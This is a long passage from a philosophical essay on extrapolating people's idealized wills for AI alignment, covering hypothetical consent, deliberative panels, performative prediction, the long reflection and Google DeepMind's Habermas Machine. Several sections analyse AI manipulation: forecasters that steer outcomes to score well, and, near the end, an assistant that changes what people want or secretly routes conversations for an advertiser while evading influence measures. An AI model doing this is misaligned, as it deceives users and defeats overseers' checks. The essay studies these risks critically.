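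The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. He imagined two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would probably have agreed beforehand to throw in any hand dealt from a short deck, but that doesn't commit him to doing so now. It only draws attention to the fairness of the rule, which the first player could have argued for directly.

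Even this much depends on why he would have agreed. If he would have given in only because he badly wanted to play, Dworkin thinks he was lucky that nobody raised the matter. The old man's predicted "yes" would likewise be worth little if he would say it mainly to please a neighbour he likes. A ban on coercion doesn't rule out that motive.

Another of Dworkin's examples is less of a problem for extrapolation. On Monday the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 because he didn't know it was valuable. On Tuesday he learns that it is. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. But the hypothetical choice in this case is less informed than his actual one, whereas an idealized will is supposed to be better informed. If a helper knew on Monday what the owner would learn on Tuesday, most of us would want the helper to tell him before he sold the painting.

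Dworkin's argument rejects the idea that a predicted agreement binds anyone, but it doesn't affect the reasons people would have for agreeing. This matters a great deal for the rota, which needs several people to commit, but less for the old man's need for company, since he needs it whether or not anyone has promised anything.

### When nobody can be asked

Doctors sometimes have to act on hypothetical consent. Dworkin discusses an unconscious, bleeding man. If there is every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin allows this because the man's will was already inclined towards the transfusion when the doctor gave it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. Dworkin also used hypothetical reasoning in his theory of justice, according to Clayton's *Rawls and Dworkin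 on hypothetical reasoning* (2015).

The old man might be in the same position one night in January, with the road closed and his telephone dead. The helper has to decide whether to send someone on foot, and can hardly do better than consider what he would want. The same goes for people not yet born, for whom Habermas allowed advocatory discourse. On the afternoon before the meeting, though, the old man is at home and the helper can ask him.

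A variation on the medical case makes the constitutive claim more attractive. Suppose an unconscious patient has always refused blood on religious grounds, and an accurate model predicts that three weeks of fair discussion would change his mind. I suspect most doctors would still think it wrong to give him blood. They would probably not think it wrong if he had refused only because he thought the bag contained poison. Both predictions concern a will he doesn't yet have, but to change his mind about the poison he would only have to learn a fact, not give up something he has lived by.

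It is hard to know how much weight to give this objection. People may object to the transfusion because they doubt that the model is perfect, or because they think doctors need an especially good reason to do things to someone's body. But if they would still object without these reasons, how a person arrives at a new will seems to matter, as well as what that will is. The old man's move from a plough to visits falls between the two patients' cases, since he learns something about his neighbours and also swallows some pride.

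### Lafont on small panels

Lafont has argued against letting small groups of citizens decide on everyone's behalf, and much of her argument also applies to modelled groups. Supporters of citizens' juries and deliberative polls say that the members mirror the public and that discussion filters out their hasty opinions. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, replies that this filtering makes the members less representative. They start out thinking much as the public does, but may think quite differently afterwards, while everyone else's views stay the same. She asks whether the people should rule as they are or as they would be after deliberating, and calls panels usurpers if they claim to speak for the people as they are.

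Someone who wasn't there also can't assume that they would have sided with the majority. Five of the twelve Bloomfield jurors did not join the majority for closing the road, and a resident of the region might have been in either group.

Fishkin answers that the reasons for a change of opinion are usually easy to identify, so the public needn't follow a panel blindly. In a deliberative poll on Japanese pensions in 2011, support for a system of private funds fell from 69% to 29%, apparently because participants realized that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Lafont persuasively replies that citizens who are convinced by the panel's reasons are trusting their own judgement, and that many who read those reasons will disagree.

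A perfect model of each person would avoid part of Lafont's objection. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines the kind of blind deference she rejects as deferring to someone without any reason to expect that they will decide as one would oneself after informed thought. The old man would have an excellent reason to expect this of a model that had never been wrong about him. In this respect, modelling every citizen would be better than convening twelve of them.

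But Lafont also thinks people who impose a rule on others owe them a justification that engages with their actual views. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. She may be completely right, and he may have nothing sensible to say, but unless she answers his concerns, he can only obey the rule, not come to accept it as his own. She could use an accurate model to find the argument that would persuade him, but she would still have to talk to him.

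The same gap between the predicted person and the actual one could spoil the helper's plan. The model predicts what the old man would want after the evening's conversation. If the helper skips the conversation and sends somebody round, the old man will still think that only charity cases have people checking on them, and he may be too embarrassed to open the door.

### Information and authority

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a related point in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, drawing on Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*. A sample that resembles the public can provide information about it, as a map does about a landscape. But the public hasn't authorized the sample to decide anything and can't hold it to account afterwards, and making the sample more accurate changes neither. Farrell suspects that engineers are drawn to representative panels partly because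 improving accuracy is the sort of problem they know how to solve.

Accurate models of individuals would also not settle how to combine their wishes, and the result can depend on the method, as it did with ordinary and quadratic voting. Revel and Pénigaud show that this can happen even when voters only rank the options. Their example has seven voters, recast here as seven households on the road. Four prefer a plough to visits and visits to alarm buttons. Two prefer visits, then alarm buttons, then the plough. One prefers alarm buttons, then visits, then the plough. If each household votes only for its favourite, the plough wins. If a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, visits beat the plough by nine points to eight.

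Revel and Pénigaud give this as one of several reasons to call the collective will indeterminate. Another is that people may express different preferences in a secret ballot than in a public one. A secret ballot protects them from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to others, and it isn't obvious which shows what they really want. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a computed judgement should help people choose a direction, as a compass does, but should not bind them.

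They ask why a sufficiently subtle machine shouldn't replace voting, as it does in Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), where a computer interviews a single citizen and then chooses the government. Part of their answer is that anyone can see that a vote counts each person once, but hardly anyone could check that the machine had treated people equally. This may be less of a problem for the perfect model, if people could test it for themselves. Their worry about contestation seems harder to resolve. Anyone who claimed to embody exactly what the people want could dismiss opponents as mistaken about their own will. For example, if an old man said he didn't want visits, the model's admirers could always answer that he would want them.

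### Robots at the gym

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has compared letting digital copies of people deliberate for them to sending robots to the gym. The robots may lift a lot of weight, but the people don't get any fitter.

How well the comparison works depends on what the lifting is for. Someone who needs a piano moved upstairs doesn't mind if a machine does it. Similarly, if a meeting's only purpose is to find out which of two ploughs to buy, an accurate forecast of the answer is as good as the meeting and saves everyone time.

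Most meetings do more than that. Neighbours who argue about the snow also learn who has a bad back and who is reliable, and some get better at arguing. The old man was lonely, and the meeting gave him part of what he needs according to the model, because he spent an evening in a warm room with people who listened to him. If a helper had spared him the trouble of attending, he would have missed some of the company the helper knew he wanted.

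Tang's comparison doesn't show that the model would be wrong about the old man's will. Someone could also accept the comparison while rejecting the constitutive claim, because it rests on the value of the discussion's effects, whether or not the discussion also gives the result any special authority.

### Permission in advance

People could give a model authority by agreeing to use it. Dworkin contrasts Rawls's imaginary contract with a real one in which a group decides beforehand how to settle its disputes. The real contract is itself a reason to settle them that way, and it usually binds even a member who misjudged their own interests. The neighbours could meet in October and agree that the helper may act on the model's forecasts while the road is closed.

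Such an agreement would work even if the old man's will were indeterminate. People sometimes let an arbitrator or a coin toss decide a matter without supposing that there is a right answer. The model's forecast would settle what the helper may do because the neighbours had agreed to let it, and it wouldn't need to be what the old man had wanted all along.

There is some evidence that people are open to this sort of arrangement. Before ChatGPT came out, researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States how an extremely capable AI should get its instructions. The AI was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. The choices included the following:

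- whatever the company that made the AI wants
- what a wide range of people say they prefer when the AI asks them
- the values of the people using the AI
- what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI, after considering many outcomes, believes would be best for society

Respondents liked the first option least, especially when asked whether they would trust such an AI. They were fairly happy with users' own values except when the AI was advising a government. The last option did best across the three settings, and options that involved reflection generally did better than the others.

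This is only slightly encouraging for extrapolation. The favourite was an AI that judges what is good for society, which needn't involve modelling a discussion or anyone's idealized will. The questions also told respondents that the AI was very wise and would carry out the intent of its instructions. In the first four trial runs, answers showed that people had not understood what kind of AI the researchers meant, so the final wording may have mattered a lot. Saying in a survey that one would trust a machine is also very different from giving it authority over one's life.

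Lafont would not be satisfied with permission alone. She argues that people who freely appoint a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can dismiss the dictator later. Unlike a dictator, an accurate personal model addresses her worry about alignment, but only for decisions that concern one person. When a decision is shared, the neighbours who would have preferred the plough may have to live with visits. Revel and Pénigaud add that permission could become impossible to withdraw in practice, because few people would feel qualified to overrule a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent.

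It also matters who decides in October. If the helper used the model to predict that the neighbours would authorize it, the neighbours still would not have authorized it. They have to hold at least one real discussion, which should probably cover what the model may decide, which discussions it should simulate and how they can stop it.

### Simulated neighbours

A bolder reply is that the discussion must take place, but already has, inside the simulation. If the simulation is detailed enough, perhaps somebody in it really hears that his neighbour minds the quiet days, thinks it over and changes his mind. Habermas's rules admit everyone able to speak and act, without specifying what participants must be made of.

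Nobody knows whether a simulation could contain people in this sense, but anyone who relies on the possibility has to accept that, if the simulated neighbours are people, what happens to them matters. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI might do to minds inside its own computations. To check for path dependence, as Leike proposed, a designer might run the evening a thousand times. Even with only three neighbours, that would create three thousand people, each remembering a life on the road and expecting to go home afterwards. Extrapolating humanity through fifty years of growing up together would involve billions of lives, with the illness and bereavement that fifty years normally bring.

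The discussion would also be a strange example of discourse, because its organizer would be deceiving the participants about where they are and what their decision is for. If they were told the truth, they would presumably talk about whether the simulation was going to end instead of about snow. Since its ending would affect them more than anyone, Habermas's principles would seem to give them a say in it.

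The simulations also raise the question of whose will they would be forming. The simulated old man and the real one might be exactly alike at noon, but by evening one has been to a meeting and the other has watched television. Some philosophers would say that both are equally good continuations of the man who existed at noon, but they are now two men who want different things. If the simulated man agrees to visits, he agrees only for himself. Likewise, a promise made by the simulated neighbour doesn't oblige the real one to visit anybody.

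A designer can avoid the moral problem by using a model that predicts what people would say without containing anyone who says it, much as Christiano's AI was supposed to reason about an emulated person without running the emulation. But then no discourse has taken place, so the designer can no longer use this reply to the constitutive claim. A detailed simulation does contain a discourse, but the people who take part in it are not the people being modeled.

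### Showing people the prediction

The helper could take the forecast to the meeting and ask people whether they accept it, which is roughly what Habermas wanted his social theorist to do. This meets most of the objections about authority, since real people then say yes or no. But they would answer after hearing what they were predicted to say, which could influence their answer.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that a public prediction can still come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let p be the share of people who the forecaster announces will approve, and let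 f(p) be the share who do approve after hearing this. The prediction is self-confirming if f(p) = p. Actual approval can't be below 0 when the forecaster announces 0, or above 1 when the forecaster announces 1. So if f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, f(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such point. Suppose that each person on a road with many residents hears the forecast for the visiting rota, imagines asking three random neighbours, and approves if at least two of them would. If the forecast is that a share p will approve, the chance that at least two would is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

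| Announced approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a forecaster announces what share of the people on the road will approve of the rota, the prediction comes true only if it is 0, 1/2 or 1. A forecaster could therefore have a perfect record by announcing either that everyone will approve or that nobody will, though the same people would say yes in the first case and no in the second.

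The even split is also correct, but it is unstable. If the forecaster announces 60%, sees 65% approval and keeps updating the announcement to match the latest result, approval rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. If the first announcement is 40%, approval falls just as quickly towards zero. Each correction makes the forecast look more like an honest response to the evidence, although the first announcement determined where the forecast would end up.

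*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which an AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Savers read the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and probabilities of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-confirming. Training an AI to be accurate doesn't solve the problem. Under the usual scoring rules, the forecaster in the road example would score higher by bringing about a unanimous result than an even split, and equally well whether that result was approval or rejection. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is often not self-confirming. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

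Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that a forecaster can do well either by "learning", which means finding out how things are, or by "steering", which means changing things to fit the forecast. For extrapolation, only learning would count as discovering somebody's will, but the neighbours' approval looks the same in both cases.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not, because the forecast gives people something to coordinate on. So if the neighbours had no settled view about visits, being told that they had one might lead them to adopt it.

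Some people are contrary instead. Suppose the old man accepts visits if he hears that his chance of accepting is 50% or less, and refuses if he hears anything higher. His response jumps at 50%, so the theorem doesn't apply, and no single announcement is right. But a forecaster who randomly announces either 49% or 51% will be right on average over many such cases, because the old man will accept about half the time. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can always find forecasts that are reliable on average in this way. Perdomo warns that someone looking at the results might conclude that the forecasts had no influence, but in the old man's case they determined every answer.

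How much this matters depends on how people respond to forecasts, which is uncertain. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether voters tend to rally to the leading party or the trailing one. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in some otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast changes with the degree of belief.

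The forecaster has less power if enough people make up their own minds. Suppose half of the people on the road ignore the forecast, and 60% of them approve of the rota. The other half respond as before. Overall approval is then 0.3 + 0.5(3p² − 2p³), and only one prediction comes true, at about 68%. In this example, there is only one such prediction whenever more than a third of the people ignore the forecast, so the forecaster can no longer choose between several. The forecast still has some effect, since 68% is more than the 60% who approve on their own judgement.

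Where several predictions would each come true once announced, an honest forecaster could announce them all by telling the neighbours that they will want the rota if they expect each other to want it, and won't if they don't. The forecaster would be accurate without steering them towards either result, but wouldn't have told them which one to bring about, so they would still have to talk about whether they wanted the rota.

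## Acting on what is settled and leaving the rest to real discussion

The helper on the rural road can do something useful that afternoon without predicting everything the old man would come to want. Whether he ends up preferring visits or an alarm button, he will need a working telephone when the road is closed. The helper could get the line repaired, leave the rest of the winter fund unspent, and offer people lifts to the meeting.

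People have suggested similar policies for powerful AI. It could act only on what every fair discussion would support, hold off on irreversible choices while people deliberate, or help them deliberate. These policies require less prediction than modeling everyone's will completely, but the people who design them can still settle a good deal before any discussion begins.

### What every fair discussion would support

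Under the most cautious rule, the helper may act on a wish only if it is part of o(i, d), the will the old man would have after discourse d, for every admissible d. Unlike CEV's convergence rule, which selects wishes that many people share, this rule selects wishes that one person would have however the conversation went. If repairing the telephone meets this condition, the old man can't complain that a different fair discussion would have turned him against it.

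Food, warmth and safety probably pass. The conditions of discussion may pass too, since the neighbours will need to be able to meet, speak freely and correct their mistakes whatever they decide. *Constructive Alignment* includes a related rule that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should try to preserve or widen that person's options. On the rural road, this rule counts against spending the whole fund on a plough that nobody would buy back.

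However, a fair discussion can lead people to give up options. The neighbours might agree to sell the hall where they meet, and someone who takes religious vows may not want to be able to reconsider. A designer who protects the hall anyway is acting on a belief in discussion. That belief may be a good one, but it is a political commitment, and the designer can't claim that every discussion would support protecting the hall.

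The shared part of a person's will may also be nearly empty. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed, under which an AI may adopt a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice the rule would probably often recommend it. If even one fair discussion would leave the old man wanting all his money spent on ploughing, the helper is not allowed to pay for the telephone repair. Doing nothing is not neutral here, because it leaves him without a working telephone in January.

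The more discussions a designer checks, the less likely they are to all agree. Suppose the old man would approve of the repair after 95% of fair discussions. If the designer simulates 20 of them, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 support it. With 100, the chance is below 1%. The designer could settle for support in nine discussions out of ten, but somebody would have to choose that figure and defend it to people in the remaining tenth.

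Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a reason to expect the shared part to shrink as AI becomes more powerful. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree on curing diseases, because health helps with almost anything. But if technology could give people exactly what each theory values, someone who values only pleasure might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences might regard as hardly a life at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each side listing the improvements it wants in order of priority. The lists may match for a long time, but eventually the next item on one could rule out what the other side wants most. The rule would therefore give more guidance about telephones and vaccines than about the choices that only a very powerful AI could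 make.

How much the helper is allowed to do also depends on which discussions the designer counts. If ten-minute meetings count, the old man will sometimes go home still wanting only a plough, and the helper is allowed to do very little. If only long meetings with a doctor present count, he may nearly always want somebody to check on him. The designer can therefore tighten the conditions until the discussions agree if he wants the helper to act, or loosen them if he doesn't.

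### Waiting while people deliberate

People could hold fair discussions instead of working out what such discussions would have in common, and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this for humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, on a "long reflection" about what kind of future to aim for. Ordinary life would continue, and people could take important steps before the reflection was finished, but they would need to be fairly confident of their direction before each irreversible one. Ord hoped they would converge on an answer, but allowed that they might have to find the best compromise.

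MacAskill took up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he now recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state of society from which people could guide themselves to a future close to the best possible.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives some mathematical support for waiting. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values before it chooses. This resembles a long-familiar result about facts, that free information never makes a rational person's choices worse on average. But the proof ignores the time and effort that reflection takes, so waiting is worthwhile only if these don't outweigh the benefit. It also leaves open how much reflection is enough.

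On the rural road, waiting could make the help come too late. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 70% chance that the old man will leave the meeting wanting visits, and that help is useless if it is the wrong kind or comes after the snow. Arranging visits now gives a 70% chance of success. Waiting for the meeting is better only if the chance that snow comes first is below 30%. This calculation treats the meeting purely as a source of information. If the old man forms his will there, waiting also gives him a say that he would otherwise lose, which might justify a somewhat greater risk.

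#### Would reflection converge?

MacAskill himself now doubts that reflection would lead people to agree. He and Moorhouse argue that people who reflect from different starting points and by different methods could end up with very different views without making any factual or logical mistakes. Superintelligent advisers might not help, since people could choose advisers with different training and personalities. Present agreement may also be a poor guide to future agreement, partly because people have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

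Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. This assumes that they walk in more or less random directions. If good arguments lead people towards the same views, more reflection brings them closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is partial agreement, in which groups that still disagree trade and compromise.

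*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) treats convergence as an optional assumption, like Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. It suggests that we stop assuming convergence for all questions, including factual ones. That seems too strong, because neighbours who disagree about the depth of the snow can measure it. Dropping the assumption is more plausible for the question of whether visits are charity or good manners.

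Waiting could be worthwhile even if people never converged. They would learn facts, discover which disagreements survive, and have time to negotiate. But the reflection would then end in a bargain whose outcome would depend on how much power each group had.

#### Deadlines, rivals and absent people

Real deliberation can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States took 20 years to change its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain, and people objected that it might treat the elderly unfairly. Rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten factors.

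Hospitals could hardly stop transplanting kidneys in the meantime, and a patient who died in the tenth year could not reconsider in the twentieth. Postponing a decision therefore usually means keeping some interim rule, and whoever chooses that rule has a lot of power. Technology makes the problem harder. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while the systems they are meant to govern change quickly.

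A pause also works only if everyone who could end it holds back. Suppose ten governments could each make some irreversible choice alone, and each independently has a 99% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all ten hold back for fifty years is under 1%. So a long reflection would probably need somebody strong enough to enforce it. MacAskill acknowledged in *What We Owe the Future* that, awkwardly, people may have to lock in some institutions first to stop anyone from locking in their values.

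Waiting helps some absent parties more than others. A reflection lasting two centuries would include many people not yet born, which no meeting today can do. It couldn't include animals, or people who will exist only if the discussion goes a certain way. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that past progress against discrimination came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude. In Habermas's terms, only advocatory discourse could help these groups. More time gives their advocates more chances to notice them, but it doesn't make the advocates' guesses any easier to check. A chicken will never form a considered will in discourse, so if its suffering matters, it must matter for some reason other than the constitutive claim.

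### The Habermas Machine

AI might make waiting less costly by making real discussion faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system for doing this at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine. It deals with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in about a quarter of an hour:

1. Around five people privately write a short paragraph each, giving their opinion and usually their reasons.
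2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The machine counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group some of the winners.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves and privately write criticisms of the one that comes first.
5. The machine produces revised statements in the same way. The participants rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

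In the third step, the machine models how the group would vote, but the people concerned then vote for themselves.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, with a bonus for winning. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time, so their criticisms seem to have improved it.

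Agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average after they used the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of people on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. In one of the main experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in a comparison experiment where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But those people couldn't answer one another either, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine increases agreement more than an ordinary argument would.

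The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Every small group discussed the same nine questions, so the assembly offers some evidence about path dependence. On five of the questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

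That is some evidence against the idea that separate discussions send people in unrelated directions, but the same machine mediated all of them. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned further towards it. This is reassuring, but their test would not detect an influence that affected every group equally.

#### Habermas and the critics

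Habermas rejected the use of his name. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project.

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation* that AI can help people deliberate, but doubts that a machine for generating consensus produces the right kind of agreement. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus misreads Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be organized to produce it. Palomo Hernández makes much the same argument in *Towards Automating Deliberation*. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to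 get their way. But they can have a good discussion and still disagree, and any agreement they reach must remain open to challenge.

Readers have some reason to associate Habermas with consensus. His principle (D) ties the validity of norms to agreement, and he once described reaching understanding as the built-in aim of speech. But for him agreement counts only if people reach it because of good reasons, whereas the machine looks for statements that people will approve of, whatever their reasons. The neighbours on the rural road would probably approve of "The road should be safe for everybody this winter", but it would not change their positions.

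Palomo Hernández also objects that a discussion using the machine can't end in disagreement. This seems overstated. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement may describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ.

A more serious objection concerns needs. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats people's preferences as if they formed outside the discussion. Participants did report moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds, so their opinions weren't fixed. But the machine chooses its first drafts by using what each person has already written to predict what they would like. If the old man writes that he wants a plough, it will predict that he would like statements about ploughs. His neighbour's remark that she minded only the days when nobody came by might be left out of the group statement. Even if it were included,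 he couldn't ask her what she meant.

The designers also make many political choices. An AI model wrote the questions by following the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. They also chose how to combine the predicted preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that an earlier version of the system could maximize either the group's total approval or the approval of its least satisfied member. Suppose three neighbours would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of ten, and would each rate another 6. The first wins on total approval, 20 to 18, but the second wins under the other rule because its lowest rating is 6 rather than 2. The same essay warns that such a system may misjudge people who don't write standard English. If it does, they would have less influence under any rule.

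Participants could make some of these choices themselves. Zaghouani proposes that people be able to trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it, challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and veto the statement. Each draft would also include a line naming unresolved conflicts. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree beforehand how to weigh approval against minority opinions. The plan seems a sensible way to contest what the machine does, but Zaghouani has not yet tested it, and somebody would still have to choose the representatives.

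### When AI joins the conversation

The Habermas Machine stays outside the group and drafts statements for it. AI agents could also join a discussion as members, and may then change the words people use to understand things. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 24, in which the share of AI agents ranged from zero to three quarters. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentences and earned more when the two were more similar. The human players knew that some partners might be AI.

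Members' final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.695 on the researchers' scale when there were no agents. Similarity was about 8% higher when an eighth of the members were agents, much lower when a third or half were, and high again, at 0.725, when three quarters were. But the mostly human groups with high agreement described a sitting rabbit, while the mostly agent groups listed triangles and squares. In the mostly agent groups, every kind of description that lasted to the end had first spread among the agents.

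People in the group with the most agents were less happy with the shared description. People in general were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance disappeared in that group. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were conforming to the group more than being persuaded.

The experiment seems to have used only one group for each proportion of agents, and all of them described the same shape. As Music Lab showed, groups can diverge by chance, so the exact pattern may not replicate. The game also paid people to match their partners, and describing a shape is very different from interpreting a need. Still, the choice of words affected what the women at Cornell could demand, and something similar could happen on the rural road. If most of the speakers at the meeting were assistants that talked about "welfare monitoring", the old man might never come up with the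 phrase "somebody to look in on me".

Designers can easily change the ratio of agents' influence on a group's ideas to their influence on its vocabulary. When a third of the members were agents, Chen and colleagues told them in one version of the game to keep to their own wording. This more than doubled the ratio compared with agents given no such instruction. Telling agents to imitate their partners reduced it by about 43%.

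### Limits on shaping preferences

According to *Constructive Alignment*, a system that helps shape people's preferences cannot treat those preferences as a fixed target. If we judge the system by how well it satisfies them, it can succeed by changing what people want. For example, an assistant that finds it hard to organize visits for an old man might do better by that measure if it talked him out of wanting them.

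Kanwal and Tran, who wrote the paper, don't think AI can avoid influencing people, so they propose limits on the influence. Besides preserving options when it is uncertain, a system should:

- avoid setting people's immediate wants against their longer-term values
- lead to outcomes that people still endorse afterwards
- change people's preferences only so much and so fast
- not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.

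These limits would rule out a good deal of manipulation. But the second limit gives little guidance where the path-dependence claim is true, because people may endorse whichever outcome they happened to reach. Kanwal and Tran also leave designers to decide how to measure a change in preferences, how much change to allow, and what to compare it with, and they acknowledge that these are partly moral choices. For example, comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is a poor standard if addiction or discrimination has already shaped what they want.

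Another weakness of the limit on how much preferences may change is that it compares what a person would want on average with and without the system. In the winter-fund example, the old man's share for visits ends at 0.35 or 0.65, which averages 0.5 if he is equally likely to meet either neighbour first. If an AI assistant arranges the conversations and always sends him to the second neighbour first, his average rises to 0.65, and the measure detects a shift of 0.15.

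But suppose the assistant sends him to the neighbour who favours ploughing whenever a plough company has paid for advertising, which happens half the time, and to the other neighbour the rest of the time. His average stays at 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, although the assistant has decided the outcome each time. Comparing the full spread of outcomes wouldn't reveal this either, because they split evenly with or without the assistant. Somebody would have to find out why the assistant chose each conversation, and the neighbours would have to decide which reasons they would accept.
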